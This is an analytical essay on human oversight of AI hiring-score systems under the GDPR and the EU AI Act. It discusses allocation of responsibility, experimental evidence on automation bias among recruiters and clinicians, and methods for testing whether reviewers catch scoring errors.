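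### Whether the AI Act works the same way

Both judgments interpret the GDPR. Neither decides who is a deployer under the AI Act, what Article 14 of that Act requires, or whether a scoring company must appoint an overseer. A maker could comply with both judgments and still break the Act, for instance by explaining every score clearly while giving nobody the means to stop a faulty system.

There is nevertheless a good case for applying the reasoning to the AI Act. The same three parties are involved, and the agency could still say that the employer decides, while the employer could still say that the agency runs the system. A reading that made neither of them responsible for oversight would defeat the purpose of Article 14, and the CJEU would take that purpose into account.

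The right to an explanation in Article 86 has a gap much like the one in SCHUFA. The right covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If the agency is the only deployer but the employer decides, then on a literal reading the applicant may have nobody to ask for an explanation. A court could close the gap by treating the agency's score as a decision, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA, or by treating the employer as a deployer. When the employer relies heavily on the score, the GDPR already gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the agency, so the gap matters most when the score has less influence.

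The arguments against are stronger under Article 14 itself. The GDPR rule applies only to solely automated decisions, so the CJEU had to find one before it could protect OQ. Article 14 has no such condition and also covers systems that only give recommendations. The provider therefore has a duty even if every employer treats the score as one factor among ten.

Applying the "draws strongly" test here could even reduce protection. A maker might argue that its customers rely on the scores only moderately, so no oversight is necessary. Whether a system materially influences decisions is relevant to its classification, but once it is classified as high-risk, the Act doesn't require a further finding that a particular customer follows its scores.

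The GDPR puts duties on the controller, while the AI Act puts them on the provider and the deployer. The same company will often be both controller and deployer, but being one does not prove that it is the other. Article 13 of the AI Act addresses part of the problem in SCHUFA by requiring the provider to give the deployer information that the bank in that case lacked.

The most defensible approach is to adopt the Court's concern about gaps but not its threshold. That concern is useful where the Act is unclear, as when an employer asks an agency for scores. It adds nothing to the maker's duty to design for oversight, which Article 14 already states clearly.

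### The person who takes the blame

Even if every organisation has a defined role, a person can be blamed for a bad decision they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

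In the warehouse example, this person might be the recruiter who signs the rejection letters. An applicant with a foreign diploma scores 74 and is rejected. When she complains, the maker points to its instructions, which describe the score as advisory. The agency points to its contract, which makes the employer responsible for all decisions. The employer points out that the recruiter was free to invite her, but the recruiter had never heard of the problem with foreign diplomas.

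Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise vague claims that a system has a "human in the loop", because they can make the system look safe without showing what the person does. They cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They also see a legal incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to mention a human without explaining what that person did.

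Wilson and colleagues say that people lose the GDPR's protections for automated decisions once a human is involved. Under SCHUFA, this claim is too broad, because a score can itself be an automated decision even if a bank employee handles the application afterwards. But their concern still holds where the recipient relies less heavily on the score.

McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly who the overseer is, but the Act does make the deployer responsible for choosing and supporting one. Employees are not separate deployers, so those duties belong to the company and not to the recruiter. This gives employees some protection against being made scapegoats, though it doesn't stop their employer from blaming or disciplining them. McClune also describes companies that let senior employees go and then rehire them as contractors to supervise the software.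 Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company remains the deployer if the contractors work under its control.

Contracts can make the problem worse. A maker might require customers to "verify every score independently" while refusing to disclose error rates or the factors behind a score. Without that information, the recruiter can't verify the scores, so the clause mainly shifts blame to the recruiter instead of safeguarding against errors.

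Contracts also have limits. Article 25 expressly preserves contracts that allocate duties differently when a company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system. It has no such provision for companies that substantially modify a system or change its purpose, and Article 26 has none for deployers. An agency can agree with an employer on who does the daily checks and who pays for a mistake, but it would be unwise to assume that this frees the agency from its own duty to assign oversight.

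A better contract gives each party responsibility for what it can control. Jones Walker recommends that agreements about AI-generated content specify who decides whether to use AI, who assesses the output and who applies the labels. An agreement on hiring scores could do the same for oversight:

- The agency checks a sample of low-scoring applications before it sends the list, and a named person there can change the list or suspend scoring.
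- The employer receives the relevant parts of the maker's instructions, including known weaknesses and error rates for different groups.
- Recruiters can ask the agency to explain a score or send the full application, and the employer waits for the answer before rejecting anyone.
- The employer reports suspected faults to the agency, which informs the maker and looks again at applicants it has already screened out.
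- The maker announces updates that could change the scores, and pays for errors that it knew about but didn't disclose.

The instructions for use can also help if they identify a known weakness and something the recruiter can do about it. For example, they could instruct the recruiter to read the full application whenever a candidate has a foreign diploma, because the score is unreliable in such cases. If the recruiter ignores that instruction despite having the time and authority to follow it, holding them partly responsible is much fairer than if the instructions had only said "Use your own judgement", which shifts responsibility to the recruiter without helping them judge.

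## Whether human decision-makers catch errors in AI advice

Clear instructions and a fair contract protect applicants only if the recruiter notices when a score is wrong. The maker of the job-matching service calls its score "advisory", assuming that recruiters will ignore bad scores if they are free to. Researchers have tested this assumption in hiring, lending and medicine by giving participants AI advice they could reject.

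### Two experiments with biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, 528 people in the United States chose job applicants to interview. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and an earlier test had shown that these four CVs were about equally good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Because participants had to pick three people, they had to favour one group or the other.

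The first vacancy came without AI advice, and the others came with simulated AI recommendations. Some were unbiased, some had a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, and some were so severely biased that they included everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The biased recommendations favoured white applicants in some cases and non-white applicants in others.

Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased and the job was high-status, they chose the AI's preferred group about 90% of the time, whether that group was white or non-white. When the bias was moderate, their choices matched the advice almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white applicants about 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations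 as poor changed their choices after seeing them.

The harm in this experiment lay in the pattern of choices, which nobody could see from four vacancies. No single choice was a mistake, since the applicants were equally qualified and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewing cases one at a time does not stop this kind of bias, but weaker evidence about whether people catch obvious mistakes, such as a low score for the best applicant. The participants came from an online panel and earned a flat fee, so professional recruiters might behave differently. The researchers discarded 429 trials because some of the recommendations contained an error, which left 1,526.

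The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, presented in 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

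One group decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

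Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. They found that people overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality, so these frequent overrides did not remove the bias from it.

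The two studies differ on how closely people follow AI, probably because the Washington participants had little else to tell the applicants apart. The professionals could compare education, income and interview scores, and had money at stake. But in both studies, biased advice led to biased choices. In its summary of the experiment, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and some participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice.

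### When the advice has a right answer

Reviewers have a better chance of catching errors in medical experiments, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer in a single case. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

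Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so these figures can't be used to predict error rates in a hospital. The run of correct suggestions at the start is realistic, however, because a recruiter using a fairly good scoring service would also see one.

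*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnosis task in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong.

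The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A recruiter has the same incentive to accept an AI score if accepting it takes one click but overriding it requires a written justification.

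One trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians copied the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is a counterexample to the laboratory results, but it doesn't show that physicians caught errors, because they would have written much the same notes if they had ignored the chatbot.

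### Green's critique and the 2024 meta-analysis

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present.

In 2022 Ben Green applied this concern to government policy. He argued that oversight rules let agencies shirk accountability because the rules rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

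*Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues (a different Wilson from the Washington study), summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not.

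Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the human or the AI alone sets a demanding standard. A recruiter using a scoring service could do worse than the service alone but still better than the recruiter would unaided. For oversight, the relevant comparison is between the AI with a reviewer and the AI without one. Newer studies add detail on what goes wrong in hiring. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals often departed from the AI's advice, but not for reasons that improved their decisions.

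### How a reviewer can add errors

Frequent overrides are not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | Override rate | Errors left |
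|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 85 |
| Too ready to override | 60 | 90 | 15% | 130 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Overrides only clear mistakes | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |

The careful reviewer catches most of the system's mistakes but misses 40 wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrides 45 right ones. That leaves 85 errors, only 15 fewer than with no review. If the reviewer overrides 90 right recommendations instead of 45, there are 130 errors, more than with no review. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds many errors.

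A more accurate system makes it harder for the reviewer to reduce errors. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the careful reviewer still catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 5% of the right ones. The reviewer now corrects 12 errors and adds 49, which leaves 57 errors instead of 20. At these rates, review reduces errors only if more than about 7.7% of the recommendations are wrong. This may explain why human-AI combinations did worse in the meta-analysis when the AI was better than the person.

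In practice, a good reviewer would probably override less often as the system improved. The example also treats all errors as equal. Wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant may be worse than interviewing an unsuitable one, and a reviewer who adds few errors can still do harm if most of them affect the same group. The calculation therefore does not justify removing the reviewer, but an employer still has to count the mistakes its recruiters introduce as well as those they correct.

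### Recruiters who improved on the AI

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, made AI recommendations fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that the portal's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through these candidates and then search for more, or skip them and search on their own.

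The study divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the algorithm's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the suggestions and 0.85 for those who looked at them before searching.

Some of this difference may be due to the vacancies, because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the job. The ratio compares contacts with the whole database, so a recruiter who fills mostly plumbing jobs will contact few women however fairly they choose. Comparing results within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the algorithm's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, an improvement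 but still some way from parity.

The study measured gender balance, not whether the candidates were suitable. But vacancies with more balanced lists received no fewer positive replies from candidates, which suggests that those lists were no less relevant. The researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Time seems to be part of the explanation. Among recruiters who used the suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.73 for the candidates they saw in a list, to 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened, to 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny is the likely reason. They also suggest that heavier workloads explain some of the variation from month to month, because recruiters are told to spend less time on each job when workloads are heavier.

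Jobindex's recruiters also had better working conditions than many overseers. They could search the whole database and find people the algorithm had left out. Their search results did not show names, photos or gender, whereas the Joint Research Centre's experiment did show gender. A recruiter who receives 20 names and scores from an agency has neither advantage.

The evidence on whether people should judge before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Judging first seems sensible because people can't rely on advice they haven't seen. But Jobindex's most balanced results, with a ratio of 0.88, came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the AI's suggestions. Without random assignment, this is weak evidence against judging first, though it suggests that seeing the suggestions does not necessarily harm a recruiter's own search.

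Training looks promising but is unproven. Some of the Washington participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and social status before reading any CVs. Their choices appeared less stereotyped, by about 13% in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In medicine, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support helps physicians more when they are also trained in how AI works. That work concerns the benefits of good advice rather than whether physicians catch bad advice.

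Recruiters also need to find out whether their decisions were right. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Feedback in hiring is incomplete because an employer can see only how the people it hired perform.

Authority has the least experimental support because none of these experiments varied it. In the same interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which suggests that authority matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding AI advice should not harm the careers of staff who are measured by how many cases they handle.

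### Checklists and experiments

Employers therefore need to know whether their own oversight arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to find out. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Researchers can also run an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

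Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can fail to identify people who follow wrong AI advice. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study would have done well on a list of qualifications, yet they still followed many of the wrong suggestions. Empirical tests measure performance directly, but they require people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

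The paper suggests combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This seems too lenient for hiring, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An employer could satisfy every item on the checklist even if its recruiters accept every score the AI gives.

More detailed checklists are still useful for finding gaps before a test. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems. They leave empirical evaluation to future work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether overseers have the right information, can spot the relevant signs in it, can interpret them correctly and are able to act, and whether a workable intervention exists. When they applied their template to a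 hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

Any test also needs a standard for what counts as an error. With made-up applications, the tester can decide in advance which scores are wrong. Unfair scores are harder to define, because fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Baum and Laux add that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", so even with a precise test result, an employer can't tell whether it has met the legal requirement.

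### What override rates can and cannot show

Override rates are a poor measure of how well people review AI recommendations, though they are appealing because the system can record them automatically. In the table above, the careful reviewer and the one who overrides at random have almost the same rate, but the first leaves 85 errors and the second leaves 180. The reviewer who overrides only 2% of recommendations does better than both.

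A low override rate can mean that the system works well, that reviewers can't tell when it is wrong, or that they aren't checking its output. These possibilities call for very different responses, and the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A sudden change is more informative. If recruiters override 8% of scores in March and 1% in June, and nobody has updated the software, the employer should find out whether the recruiters have stopped reading the applications.

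Agreement with AI advice is also ambiguous. A recruiter who rejects an applicant with a score of 30 may have been persuaded by the score or may have reached the same view independently. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment with image-labelling tasks, addresses this by asking workers for their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, so the researchers can see when someone changes their mind. The method also shows workers that someone is tracking how often they adopt the advice, which could affect their behaviour.

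A recruiter could likewise record "invite" or "reject" after reading an application, then see the score and make a final decision. The employer could count how often seeing the score led the recruiter to correct a mistake and how often it led to a new one. This would take extra time, so the employer might do it only for a random sample of applications.

### Testing the employer's recruiters

Suppose an employer with ten recruiters wants to know whether they catch errors in the job-matching service's scores. It adapts AESIA's forced-error method by mixing 20 made-up applications with wrong scores into 180 with correct scores. Half of the wrong scores undervalue foreign diplomas, and the rest come from misread employment dates. The recruiters know that the company tests them from time to time, but not which applications are tests. The made-up applications must stay out of real hiring decisions.

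The correct scores matter as much as the wrong ones, because without them the employer can't count mistaken overrides. The share of wrong scores should also be close to the share recruiters see in practice. If half the scores in the test were wrong, recruiters would soon become suspicious and perform better than usual.

If the recruiters catch 12 of the 20 wrong scores and override 9 of the 180 correct ones, their rates match the careful reviewer's, at 60% and 5%, and their review appears to reduce errors. But with only 20 wrong scores, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. At 36%, the recruiters would leave 109 errors per 1,000 recommendations, compared with 100 if they did nothing, so the employer can't yet tell whether their review helps.

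With 1,000 applications and 100 wrong scores, the same results would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. Even at 50%, the recruiters would leave 95 errors, if the 5% rate of mistaken overrides is accurate. At five minutes per application, this test would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for each recruiter. A large employer could spare the time. For a small one, the maker could organise a test with several customers, though each employer would still need to check that its own recruiters work under similar conditions.

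The employer should measure the two kinds of error separately. Recruiters might catch nearly all the misread dates, which they can check against the CV, but almost none of the undervalued diplomas, because they, like the software, lack information about foreign universities. The overall catch rate would then look acceptable despite a serious failure for applicants with foreign diplomas. Giving recruiters more time per application wouldn't help much with this problem. They would need information about the diplomas, or someone would have to correct the scoring.

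Even if the first result is good, the employer should repeat the test after a few months, and after any update that affects the scores, because people's use of a tool can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions to fit a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. Recruiters may instead come to rely more on the tool if, after months of good scores, they decide that checking is a waste of time.

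### False comfort or a reason for better design

These experiments can support the pessimistic view, close to Green's, that a legal duty to provide a human overseer lets organisations use systems they ought to fix or abandon. The Joint Research Centre's results fit this view well. Removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender discrimination, but professionals still followed the other model after being told it discriminated. An employer that responds to a biased score by adding a reviewer instead of fixing the model may have chosen the weaker remedy.

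Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that people become less able to override a system when it is good, and that procedures such as assigning and training an overseer are poor evidence that the overseer can do so. Gaube and colleagues also warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. If both are right, better scoring models will make errors rarer but leave recruiters less able to find the ones that remain.

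Others conclude that oversight needs better design. The Washington researchers, whose results are among the most discouraging, would still keep people in hiring decisions. They recommend evaluating people and AI together and training decision-makers to recognise bias. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to stop relying on individuals alone and to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Gaube and colleagues, like Baum and Laux, propose separate layers of oversight, and they would let the people who look for patterns have the system retrained.

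The pessimistic view is more convincing as a criticism of how many organisations practise oversight, with one person who sees a recommendation and can click to reject it, than as an objection to Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective and specifically mentions automation bias. Experiments in which such oversight fails show what would not comply. But *How to Test for Compliance* points out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, and organisations can always explain afterwards why theirs was the best possible. Better design therefore depends on someone being willing to test it and act on a bad result.

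It would be reasonable to treat the recruiters' review of the job-matching service's scores as unproven until the employer has tested whether they catch errors. If they don't, the employer can ask the maker to fix the scoring, withhold scores until recruiters have read the applications, or stop scoring the applicants whom the system misjudges. A second signature from someone who sees only the same score would be cheaper, but that person would be no better able to tell that the score was wrong.
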